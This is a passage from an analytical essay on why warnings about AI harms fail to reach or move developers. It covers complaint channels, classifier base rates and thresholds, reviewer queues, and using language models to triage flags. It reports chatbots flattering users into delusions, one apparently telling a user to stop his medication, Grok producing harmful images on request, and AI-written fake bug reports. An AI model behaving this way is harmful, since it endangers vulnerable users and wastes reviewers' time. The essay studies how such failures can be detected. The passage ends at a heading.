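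Jones pointed out that Microsoft already had a mature system for receiving and tracking reports of security flaws. There was no equivalent for AI flaws, a gap that proposals for a standard way to report them aim to close. The problem was made worse because Microsoft sold the product and OpenAI made the model, so each company could reasonably think complaints should go to the other.

By early March 2024, Jones's post on an internal forum had drawn more than 70,000 views, and he had written to members of Congress, the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that CNBC successfully repeated his tests. According to Fortune (2024), Microsoft replied that it had recommended he use its "robust internal reporting channels", though he had been using them since December. Microsoft blocked several prompts in March.

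Some of this information did reach people who could act. OpenAI had disclosed in October 2023 that DALL·E 3 could add suggestive images of women to harmless requests. Jones also met managers responsible for Copilot Designer, and he writes that Microsoft refused his recommendation to withdraw it. People with authority had heard at least some of his case and disagreed, perhaps for defensible reasons, since withdrawing a product is a drastic remedy. The reports sent to the five-person address are a clearer failure because, by his account, the product's managers never received them.

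### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

People outside a company can also complain to a regulator. In March 2025 a woman told the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, that her son had suffered a "delusional breakdown" and that ChatGPT had told him to stop taking his medication and stop listening to his parents. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists this as one of seven complaints to the agency alleging that chatbots had caused or worsened delusions and paranoia.

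Seven complaints is very few for products with hundreds of millions of users. A family in a psychiatric emergency has more urgent things to do than write to a trade regulator, and many people would never think of it. The FTC can investigate a company or sue it, but it cannot retrain a model, so a complaint filed there reaches engineers only indirectly. Still, this one described the harm plainly, in the same month that Altman was receiving the emails from delighted users.

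### A harm that nobody was searching for

Those emails reached someone with authority, since they went straight to the chief executive, but OpenAI had no way to find out how many more such users there were. Its investigators looked for three things, fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, which all involve a user doing something forbidden, often to somebody else. A man who believes he has discovered a new mathematics breaks no rule, so a search for rule-breaking misses him and gives the same empty result as it would if no users were in trouble.

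OpenAI had other evidence in March, the month the emails arrived. With a team at MIT, its researchers had analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. The findings went online that month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This did not prove that ChatGPT was the cause, since lonely or troubled people may use it more. The safety researchers thought about prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, but were unsure how strongly to push the product team. Some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorously designed, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, and the idea lapsed for months.

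The company's leaders had the emails, its researchers had the findings on heavy use, and anyone could use the classifiers from the same line of research. Each was weak evidence alone, but together they gave a fairly good reason to examine a sample of long conversations for signs of delusion.

OpenAI published its estimate only after releasing GPT-5 in August. It estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate does not measure how many of them ChatGPT had made worse, and some would have been ill anyway. According to Georgetown Law (2025), OpenAI did not describe its method in detail or commit to regular updates, and it warned that later figures might not be comparable.

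Once the harm had been named, OpenAI could work on it. The company revised the specification that guides ChatGPT's behaviour and, by its own measure, cut responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65 to 80 percent compared with August, according to Platformer. But the estimate of affected users came too late to describe the worst period. It covers users of the safer model, so it does not show the share in May, when Brooks was talking to GPT-4o.

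### The warnings of 2020 and 2023

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, said this behaviour was new to the company. That may be true of the cosmic revelations, but OpenAI's staff had seen people become dependent on its models years earlier. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, the app Replika used OpenAI's technology to provide artificial friends. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies.

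Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the underlying model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes answered with disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger and some colleagues considered Replika's use of the technology too risky, while others argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its tools for "adult content". Krueger later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

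The 2021 rule may help explain why the warning did not last. The staff had worried about emotional dependence and vulnerable users, but the rule was about sexual material, which is far easier to define and detect. A chatbot could comply with the rule and still persuade someone that he was saving the world. Adler, one of the employees who had studied Replika's users, had left OpenAI before the emails arrived.

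In November 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard also warned, in an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. He was working mostly from theory at the time, according to Weird Darkness' *The Chatbot That Convinced People It Was Alive*. By August 2025 he was reporting many emails from chatbot users.

Østergaard had identified the harm and the people most at risk about sixteen months before the emails. Neither warning could have shown OpenAI how common the problem would be, but a hypothesis is enough to justify adding a monitoring category. A company that rebuilt its monitoring around every hypothesis in a medical journal would have little time for other work, but checking a sample of conversations for this harm would have cost OpenAI little compared with what it spent on each update.

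### How often no alarm goes off

In *Evaluation Blindness*, independent researcher Bajaj (2026) tried to measure how often monitoring misses failures by classifying 36 documented incidents from court papers, regulators' files, company reports, academic papers and the press. Nineteen (53%) were "silent", meaning that no alert went off and people discovered the failure through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The 53% excludes the dataset's 14 synthetic cases, which were assembled from anonymised company experience.

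The paper scores detection as 1 if at least one monitor in use departs from its normal range during the failure, and 0 if none does. When the score is 0, the blindness is "structural" if no monitor could have caught the failure from the signals available, and "incidental" if a suitable monitor was possible but nobody had installed it. Brooks's case looks incidental, because Adler could run OpenAI's own classifiers on the transcript afterwards.

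The 53% figure is less reliable than it looks. Bajaj assigned all the labels. A second engineer agreed with her on the type of failure in all 20 incidents checked, but did not independently judge which incidents were silent. Five of the 19 silent cases are failures of the evaluation system, which the paper defines as silent. Without that type, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. The collection also extends well beyond chatbots to systems such as the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which dates from 1999 and whose errors led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people.

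Selection distorts the figure in both directions. Courts and regulators see severe incidents, and seldom see faults that an alarm catches within minutes, which inflates the silent share. Undiscovered failures are also silent, and leaving them out lowers it. The figure is therefore not a rate for deployed AI in general. It is reasonable evidence that serious failures often come to light through people, as many incidents did in Yan and colleagues' analysis of AI cloud services, and that a company that handles complaints poorly would have missed many of them.

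### Unforeseen harms and the privacy of chats

Developers have two serious replies. The first is that nobody can list every harm in advance, as Kwon's remark about a new behaviour suggests. This is partly right, since few people in 2024 would have put "convinces recruiter he has broken encryption" on a list of things to monitor. But a list does not have to be complete if someone reads the reports that fall outside it. The emails to Altman, Brooks's messages to support and Jones's reports all described something that the existing categories did not cover. Reading them required staff with time and a way to pass them on, which is easier than predicting every harm.

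Privacy is the harder objection. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a doctor, and a company that searches their conversations for signs of psychosis creates sensitive health information about them, some of it wrong. Users who know this, including some the chatbot was helping, may stop confiding in it. OpenAI was already searching chats for other purposes in early 2025 and has since begun searching for signs of suicide and self-harm, so it evidently does not think these drawbacks rule out such searches. But searching for distress, unlike searching for fraud, singles out people who have done nothing wrong.

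How much a search intrudes on users' privacy depends on what the company examines. The classifiers Adler used score the chatbot's replies, so a developer could use them to count how often its model tells people they are uniquely gifted. This would not require diagnosing anyone or having an employee read a chat, though software would still have to process private conversations. The count would not identify the person who needs help, but it could show that the model had a problem. The privacy objection hardly applies to Brooks, who had offered OpenAI the transcripts himself.

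## False alarms and the choice of threshold

A report that reaches the right person may still get no response, because that person knows most such reports are false alarms. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program for transferring data that is used in phones, cars and games consoles. He wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that, by early July 2025, only about 5% of that year's reports of security flaws in curl had turned out to be genuine. Someone who dismissed every report unread would have been right about 95% of the time but would have left all the genuine flaws unfixed.

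Chatbot developers have the same problem, but with far more users and much rarer harms. Whether they should act on a report or flag depends on how likely it is to be real and how bad it would be to act on a false one or ignore a real one.

### Why most flags are false

The sensitivity of a test is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. The base rate is the share of all users or conversations in which the harm is present. A reviewer looking at a flag wants to know something else, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases that are real. Bayes' rule gives it:

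positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The top line counts the real cases that the test flags. The bottom line adds the harmless cases that it flags by mistake.

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, or 560,000 of 800 million. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% would correctly flag 504,000 of them. It would also flag 1% of the other 799.4 million users, adding about 7.99 million false flags, so only about 6% of all flags would be correct.

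For a rarer harm, suppose that 800 of the 800 million users are planning violence (nobody knows the true number) and that the classifier has the same sensitivity but a higher specificity, 99.9%. It would flag 720 of the 800, along with about 800,000 people who are not planning violence, so only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 1.1 million harmless users.

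OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. When a disease is that rare, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Measured error rates can be much worse than the ones assumed here. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests AI tools that look for false references in scientific papers. If 2% of references are false, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are sound, because it is only about twice as likely to flag a false reference as a sound one. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the false references, but an even smaller share of their flags was correct, because they flagged so many sound references. A developer who advertises a high detection rate therefore tells outsiders very little about how far to trust a flag.

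Courts have had the same problem. According to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, major studies of pretrial risk-scoring tools rarely report positive predictive value at the thresholds courts use. One such tool hardly changed how many people were detained. The paper suggests that judges may have sensed how little information a "high-risk" label gave them. This is speculative but plausible. Similarly, a reviewer who finds one real case in a thousand alarming flags will probably start to skim them.

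The 0.07% estimate is open to this kind of error. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule, and the labelling software wrongly marks 0.1% of the rest, about half of the violations it counts are false. OpenAI's post gives no error rate for its count. If its software caught 90% of real cases and wrongly marked three harmless users in 10,000, the true figure would be about 356,000 people rather than 560,000.

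The same paper notes in favour of false flags that experts who checked them usually found borderline material. Some of the 7.99 million people in the first illustration would presumably be distressed, though not psychotic, and might benefit from a gentler answer.

### Where to draw the line

Raising a classifier's threshold reduces false flags but misses more real cases. Suppose a higher threshold in the first illustration raised specificity to 99.9% but cut sensitivity to 60%. About 30% of flags would then be real, a great improvement for the reviewers, but the classifier would miss 224,000 people in trouble instead of 56,000.

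Choosing between the two settings requires a view of what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a given case is real, C_false the cost of acting on a harmless case, and C_miss the cost of leaving a real one alone. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is the better choice when p × C_miss is larger than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to:

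p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

In the violence illustration, p is 0.090%. If a missed attacker is 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, the line is at 1 in 1,001, or 0.100%, and the flags fall just below it. If a miss is 2,000 times worse, the line drops to 0.050% and the rule is to act on all 800,700 flags. The answer changes at a ratio of about 1,111. Hardly anyone has moral intuitions precise enough to distinguish a ratio of 1,000 from one of 2,000, yet two people who agree on every fact about the classifier could disagree about what to do because they chose different ratios.

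The rule also simplifies. It assumes that acting always prevents the harm. If acting works only half the time, a ratio of 2,000 has the effect of a ratio of 1,000, and the flags fall below the threshold again. The rule also assumes that every false alarm does the same harm, though 800,000 visits would overwhelm the police long before the last one. Finally, 0.09% is an average. Some flagged users will have written far more alarming things than others, so a sensible developer would apply the rule to each case rather than the whole batch.

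The harm from a false alarm also depends on the action taken. Having someone read the conversation takes a few minutes of staff time and intrudes somewhat on the user's privacy, so a low probability of misuse is enough to justify it. Reporting an innocent person to the police can hurt them badly, so a report requires a much higher probability. A flag that is far too weak to justify calling the police may still justify reading the conversation.

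In practice, the developer mostly decides how many false alarms to accept to avoid one miss. The decision is implicit in the choice of threshold and usually isn't written down. OpenAI comes close to admitting this in its footnote, where it says that getting useful recall (another word for sensitivity) means tolerating some false positives. Legislators occasionally make the decision instead. For example, American law requires companies to report child exploitation material they find, which largely removes their discretion. The people who would suffer from a miss or a false accusation have almost no say in where the threshold is set.

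### What makes user reports noisy

Reports from the public are harder to assess than a classifier's flags because nobody can measure the public's sensitivity and specificity. Some reports are jokes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that after the April 2025 update made GPT-4o very flattering, one user mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea "has potential". The joke was a good test for flattery that anyone could repeat, but a reviewer might have dismissed it as a prank.

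Some people deliberately provoke a model to test it or embarrass its maker. Their results show what the model can do when provoked, but not how often it behaves that way with other users. Screenshots are even weaker evidence, because anyone can edit one in a few minutes, and a genuine one may leave out an earlier message in which the user told the model what to say.

Counting reports helps less than one would expect, because twenty similar complaints may come from twenty witnesses or from one viral post that nineteen people copied. News coverage also prompts people to report things they would otherwise have ignored, which is one reason Mengesha and colleagues distrust raw incident counts. Later methods for pooling many weak reports are meant to correct for some of these problems.

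Software can sort the reports, but it adds errors of its own. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) measured a classifier that filed AI security incidents under standard headings. The share of incidents under a heading that belonged there ranged from 13% to 93%. The classifier had trouble distinguishing incidents in which a chatbot revealed its hidden instructions from those in which an attacker tricked it into ignoring them. A team that relied on such a classifier could see a category full of misfiled reports and wrongly conclude that the category was mostly noise.

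Developers may also be unable to reproduce the problem described in an honest report. Chatbots generate text partly at random, so the same question can get a bad answer once and a good one the next time. The developer may try the prompt, see nothing wrong and close the complaint.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. The complaints did not concern misuse, but they are a useful case because Anthropic later established the cause, which showed that the users were right. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the problem to three separate bugs in the systems that run the models.

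The first bug, introduced on 5 August, sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 25 and 26 August, Anthropic introduced two more bugs. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes made the software ignore the most probable next word. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the first bug much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

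The early complaints were easy to miss. Suppose, for illustration, that users are unhappy with 5% of answers when nothing is wrong. Even if every misdirected request produced a bad answer, the first bug would initially have raised that to only about 5.8%, compared with about 20% at its peak. Any realistic starting figure would make the early rise look small. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problem at first looked like normal variation in performance.

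The complaints also contradicted one another. The faulty routing tended to keep a user on the wrong server, so one person could get a run of bad answers while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server, whereas on Google's cloud service the bug affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests. The third bug could corrupt an answer but not recur when someone sent the same prompt again, and it behaved differently when engineers had debugging tools switched on. Anthropic described the result as "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause".

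Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change, because Anthropic had no clear way to compare online complaints with its record of recent changes.

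Noise is a fair excuse for much of this delay. The first bug lasted 30 days, but for 24 of them it affected fewer than one request in a hundred, and Anthropic corrected the routing six days after the jump in complaints. The failure to connect complaints with changes is harder to excuse, because a dated list of both would have been easy to keep. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs.

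Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a very similar case from the following spring. In early March 2026, the company began investigating complaints that were again hard to tell from normal variation, and its staff and tests could not at first reproduce the problems. One of the three causes was a bug that made Claude forget its earlier reasoning. An unrelated change had hidden the bug in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it, and finding the root cause took more than a week.

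Anthropic had less excuse for responding slowly to another of the causes, its decision on 4 March to have Claude Code think less by default so that it would answer faster. Users soon said that it felt less intelligent. Anthropic knew exactly what it had changed and when, so these complaints were not hard to explain. But it had judged the trade-off worthwhile, and it first tried to make the setting easier to find. It reversed the decision only on 7 April, after a month of feedback. Fortune (2026) reported that the slow response was testing developers' loyalty.

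### curl and the machine-written reports

The curl project shows how much time false alarms can take from the people who review them. Its security team had seven members in 2025, most of them part-time, and some had only about three hours a week for curl. Stenberg wrote that each report took three or four of them perhaps half an hour each, and sometimes as long as three hours. With 19 false reports for every genuine one, the team was spending at least 28 person-hours on false alarms per real flaw.

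About a fifth of the reports that year were what Stenberg called AI slop, text generated with a chatbot and sent in without checking. The rewards curl paid for genuine flaws also attracted people hoping for easy money, and in *curl bug-bounty stats* Stenberg put the share of reports that described no bug of any kind at 65.3%. But AI made bad reports look good, as with one from May 2025 that Brockmeier (2026) describes in *Open source security in spite of AI*. It came with a demonstration of the attack and the output of a debugging session. The function said to contain the flaw did not exist in curl, and the debugging session was fake. Stenberg admitted that he had wasted far too much time on the report.

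Long, careful, technical writing used to be a fairly reliable sign that the sender had done some work. Now that a chatbot can produce it in seconds, it is hardly evidence of that, and a reviewer who has been fooled a few times will distrust the next careful report too. Stenberg estimated that by early 2026 one report in 20 or 30 was real, compared with one in six in the past.

The curl project stopped paying rewards for bug reports at the end of January 2026. According to *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, the scheme had by then led to 87 confirmed flaws and cost more than $100,000. Less than three months later, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem. Between 15% and 16% of reports were now genuine, and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, so the team was receiving roughly six times as many genuine reports as in the first half of 2025.

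So better reports did not mean less work. In the autumn Stenberg described an "avalanche" of reports, many about real but trivial flaws that AI models had found by combining options nobody would use together. Since 26 October 2026, the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them. *Scrutinize our assessments* invites outsiders to object if they think the team has rated a flaw too low. Stenberg also said he would reject more reports of flaws that harm no actual users. He was raising the threshold openly and giving his reasons, which AI developers rarely do.

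The curl team still recognized a serious report. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. She supplied everything needed to reproduce it. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks.

### When noise excuses a delay

Tong's report succeeded despite the many others because the team could reproduce the failure it described. Trying to reproduce a failure is a very good test of whether a report is real. Suppose that only 5% of reports are real, and that attempts to reproduce a failure succeed for 90% of real reports and appear to succeed for 1% of false ones. One success raises the probability that the report is real from 5% to 83%. A second, independent success raises it to 99.8%. After two successes, it hardly matters how many other reports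 were false or whether the sender was joking.

Noise is therefore a good reason not to pursue a single report when checking it would be slow or impossible. It excuses Anthropic for most of August 2025. It partly excuses OpenAI for not pursuing the first delighted emails, since Allan Brooks's delusion developed over three weeks of conversation and nobody could have reproduced it in an afternoon. It is also a serious defence when a flag concerns one person's intentions, which nobody can reproduce.

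The excuse fails for Grok because anyone with an X account could test it by replying to a photo. In the Reuters count of 2 January 2026, Grok complied fully with about one request in five. At that rate, someone at xAI who made ten attempts would have had about a 90% chance of getting at least one image of the kind people were complaining about. The test would have taken a few minutes and could have used photos of consenting colleagues.

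xAI could reply that a successful test shows only that a failure is possible, not that it is common. That is true, and it matters for private chats. Grok was posting these images in public, though, where the company could count them as easily as Reuters did. Nor can xAI say that the original warning was lost among thousands of others, because Grok began refusing the reported phrase within weeks of the first article. The company had found the signal in the noise by the end of May 2025, seven months before the surge.

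## How many flagged cases people can review

Anyone could test Grok by replying to a photo, but settling most flags on private chats requires someone to read the chats. Even a developer that has chosen its threshold well needs enough reviewers. The violence illustration in the previous section produced about 800,700 flags, of which 720 were real. If that many flags arrive every week and one person can review 500 a week, the company needs about 1,600 reviewers.

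Reviewing 500 cases a week means handling 100 a day, at just under five minutes each. Some evidence on whether people can work that fast comes from Kenya, where employees of the outsourcing firm Sama labelled disturbing text for OpenAI. Perrigo (2023) investigated their work for TIME in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. Workers said they had to read and label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the figure at 70, according to LADbible. At those rates, one person would label between 350 and 1,250 passages in a five-shift week, so the 800,700 flags would need between about 640 and 2,290 people. The passages ran from 100 words to more than 1,000. Labelling a passage is easier than deciding whether its author is dangerous, so 500 a week is probably optimistic for safety reviewers.

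### Why a nearly full team is slow

A team that can review 100 cases a day can handle 99 a day, but with delays, because cases do not arrive evenly. If few cases arrive in the morning, the reviewers run out of work, and they cannot save the unused hours for the afternoon, when thirty cases may arrive at once.

The simplest mathematical model of a queue treats the team as a single desk that takes cases in order of arrival. Cases arrive at random, and the time each one takes also varies at random. If the team can handle μ cases a day and λ arrive, the average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is:

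mean time in system = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

The delay therefore depends on the difference between how many cases a team can review and how many arrive. The table shows this delay for a team that can review 100 cases a day.

| Arrivals per day | Mean time to a decision | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 days | 1 |
| 90 | 0.1 days | 9 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |
| 110 | no stable average | grows by 10 a day |

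When arrivals rise from 90 to 99 a day, the work grows by a tenth, but the average case takes ten times as long to get through review. At 99 a day, about one case in twenty takes more than three days. A delay that long hardly matters for a complaint about tone, but it matters a great deal if the user has written about doing something harmful within days.

At 110 arrivals a day, the team falls further behind every day. After 100 days it has 1,000 unread cases, and a new one waits ten days to be reviewed. Working harder for a week does not solve this, because the backlog starts growing again as soon as the reviewers return to their normal pace.

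A temporary surge can also create a lasting backlog. Suppose the team can review 100 cases a day and normally gets 90, but a news story pushes that to 200 a day for one week. The surge adds 700 cases to the backlog. When volume returns to normal, the team can clear only ten of them a day, so it needs another 70 days to catch up.

Real review teams are more complicated than this, since several people work in parallel and can take urgent cases first. But a team still needs a good deal of idle time to review cases quickly, and that time looks like a waste of money to a finance department.

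### What a full queue does to judgement

A company with too many flags to review can hire more reviewers or raise the classifier's threshold, which is much quicker. In the previous section's psychosis illustration, the higher threshold would cut the number of flags from about 8.5 million to 1.1 million. If people had to review them all within a week, the company would need about 2,300 reviewers instead of 17,000. But the classifier would also miss another 168,000 people in trouble. The threshold would then depend on how many reviewers the company had hired, when ideally it would depend on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Outsiders couldn't easily discover this.

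Sorting by urgency is a better response, though it makes other cases wait longer. If 20 of the 110 daily cases are labeled urgent, the team can read those first and then 80 of the other 90. The remaining ten wait, and if new cases keep overtaking them, nobody ever reads them. Sorting works well when the labels are right. A threat that includes a name and a date will be labeled urgent, but a long, friendly conversation about a new theory of numbers probably won't be. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was not searching for that kind of distress at all in early 2025. Harms that fit no clear category are likely to wait longest, and a new failure mode will often be hard to categorize at first.

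Reviewers in a hurry also see only a small part of a long conversation. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer can read roughly 1,200 words in five minutes. Allan Brooks's exchange with ChatGPT ran to about a million words, which would take one person some 67 hours to read. OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to consider the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, but in five minutes they could read only about 0.1% of this one. A randomly chosen page might well show a cheerful man and an encouraging chatbot, because the trouble was in how the conversation developed over three weeks.

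Steven Adler, who studied the Brooks transcript, told Fortune (2025) that people know AI makes mistakes but still hope there are humans "watching the system and catching the worst edge cases". He said the human safety nets did not seem to have worked as intended in this case.

Reviewer fatigue is another problem. In the violence illustration, a reviewer who reads 500 flags a week sees a real case about once a fortnight, after more than a thousand false ones. Experiments on visual search have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and the same may well happen when people read chats. Suppose reviewers wrongly dismiss one real case in five. They would then recognise only 576 of the 800 people planning violence, or 72%, although the system's maker could truthfully advertise 90% detection.

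The content makes the work harder. The Kenyan workers said that reading the passages had left them mentally scarred. They also said they could earn commissions for accuracy and speed. Paying for speed is risky because reviewers can get through a doubtful case fastest by dismissing it.

### OpenAI's small team

OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it sends the conversations of users who are planning to harm others to "a small team" that can ban accounts, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police*. The Pulitzer Center's December 2026 investigation, *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, describes "a tiny group" that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones.

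Suppose a company has 20 reviewers who each read 500 flags a week. Together they could read 10,000, or about one in 80 of the flags in the violence illustration. The company would have to either make its classifier about 80 times less likely to flag a harmless user or leave nearly all the flags unread.

If flagged cases arrive faster than the team can review them, delays grow until the company hires more people, flags fewer chats or abandons old cases. Users and police therefore cannot plan around a fixed delay. The company can truthfully state that people review dangerous conversations, even though they may not review a particular one until after the danger has passed.

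Outsiders can seldom tell whether slow review or another fault caused a missed warning. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) reported on warnings that had not reached families. This kind of failure could happen because a classifier flags nothing, a reviewer gets to the case late, or the system does not send the message. More staff would help only with late review. A bigger team also might not have changed the outcome at Tumbler Ridge. *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter's Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident* (Christian) recounts that employees had seen the flagged chats and urged OpenAI's leaders to warn the police.

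### The contractors of Project Lily

OpenAI has far more people reading chats for another purpose, which is to improve ChatGPT's replies. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, a 404 Media article, that the company was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and to rate and criticise the replies. Internal documents show them training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human.

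According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), the contractors do not see usernames, but they do see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes indicates where the person may live. OpenAI filters personal information out of the chats but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review for users who have turned on the setting that allows it.

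OpenAI has hundreds of contractors rating replies and only a "small team" reviewing flagged cases, but that difference doesn't quite show that it cares more about polish than about safety. Part of the contractors' work is safety work, since it includes checking for sycophancy, the fault behind the April 2025 rollback. The two groups also need different skills and powers. Contractors rating anonymous replies cannot ban anyone, and few people would want hundreds of temporary workers deciding whom to report to the police.

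The project shows that OpenAI can recruit and organise hundreds of readers when it wants to. It also weakens the argument that privacy prevents the company from having more people read chats. However, Cox quotes someone who works with the prompts and doubts that users know about it. OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it had told users, and pointed to a help page only after the story was published.

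The contractors could help find flaws in the product, though they would rarely find dangerous users. Suppose 300 of them each read one conversation from each of 100 randomly chosen users a day. By OpenAI's 0.07% estimate, about 21 of those 30,000 users would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Not every conversation would reveal those signs, but over a month the contractors would probably see enough cases to notice a pattern, provided they had somewhere to report them. If one user in a million is planning violence, the contractors would come across one about every 33 days, and they would not know that user's name.

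### What happened to reports of child abuse

The CyberTipline, the American system for reporting suspected child sexual exploitation, has faced this problem for years on a much larger scale. NCMEC, which runs it, received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. The number fell partly because NCMEC had begun letting companies bundle many reports about one viral image or video into a single report. The 2024 reports covered 29.2 million separate incidents.

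The bottleneck is at the police forces that receive reports from NCMEC. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found in 2024 that officers were overwhelmed by the volume and struggled to decide which reports to investigate first. Many reports lacked basic details about the offender or the victim, and two reports could look alike even though only one led to someone who was abusing a child.

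Companies have to report child sexual abuse material and risk little by reporting too much, so each can clear its own queue by passing cases to somebody else. If OpenAI kept up its pace from the first half of 2026 for a full year, its reports would equal a little over 1% of the 2024 total. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announces a new detection tool, released in November, and support for police investigators. Offering both makes sense because better detection with the same number of investigators mostly makes the queue longer.

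Chat flags are harder to merge than flags on abuse images. Software can recognise many abuse images because they match known files, and merging the duplicates loses little. But two users who write about attacking a school are separate cases, even if they use similar words.

### Machines as first reviewers

Developers can reduce the number of cases people must review by having a language model read the flags first and pass on only the worrying ones. A model can read all million words of a conversation like Brooks's, does not get bored by repeated false alarms, and can work through a surge overnight. Some human reviewers have also turned to AI. A 404 Media investigation found that contractors reviewing OpenAI-related outputs had lost their jobs or projects for using AI tools against the rules, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Contractors Hired To Humanise ChatGPT Were Caught Using AI* (2026).

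Having a model review the flags first could greatly reduce the number of reviewers needed. Suppose the model reviews all 800,700 flags, passes 95% of the real cases to people and dismisses 99% of the false ones. People would then receive 684 real cases and about 8,000 false ones. Eighteen reviewers could handle those instead of 1,600, and one case in 13 would be real instead of one in 1,100. However, the model would wrongly dismiss 36 real cases, in addition to the 80 that the original classifier missed.

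That 99% is probably too high. The false flags are cases that one classifier has already got wrong, such as thriller writing, bitter jokes and descriptions of films, and a second model may well make the same mistakes. If it dismissed only 90% of them, people would have to read about 80,700 cases a week, which would take 161 reviewers, and fewer than one case in 100 would be real. Some models do far worse on other tasks. If the second model were no better at dismissing false flags than GPT-5.1 was at spotting false references, the share of cases that are real would rise only from one in 1,100 to about one in 560.

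There is little published evidence on how well models do this job. The closest figures are for short safety summaries that a model writes to give ChatGPT context in sensitive conversations. OpenAI reports that, across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Summaries like these could help a reviewer with a conversation too long to read. But a reviewer deciding whether to call the police would want to know how serious the errors are, and the average accuracy score doesn't show that. If the scale starts at 1, a 4.34 could mean that most summaries contain a trivial slip, or that one in six is entirely wrong and the rest are perfect.

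The model is hard to audit by having people read a random sample of the flags it dismissed, because so few of them are real. In the more generous example, the model dismisses about 792,000 flags a week, of which 36 are real, or one in 22,000. Someone who read 1,000 dismissed flags would have less than a 5% chance of finding even one mistake, so finding none would reveal almost nothing about how many dangerous users the model had let through.

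A developer can avoid this by planting cases whose answer it already knows. If it mixed 200 disguised real cases into the pile and the model dismissed ten, it would have a usable estimate of the miss rate from 200 readings instead of many thousands. It could test its human reviewers the same way. But planted cases resemble harms the company has already recognised, so a model could catch every one of them and still dismiss the next case like Allan Brooks's.

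## Why warnings lose to favourable metrics

A warning can reach decision-makers in time and still fail to persuade them. In April 2025, experienced staff at OpenAI told colleagues who were deciding whether to launch a ChatGPT update that the new model seemed wrong. The company launched it anyway because the measurements looked good, and withdrew it within days.

### The launch of HH

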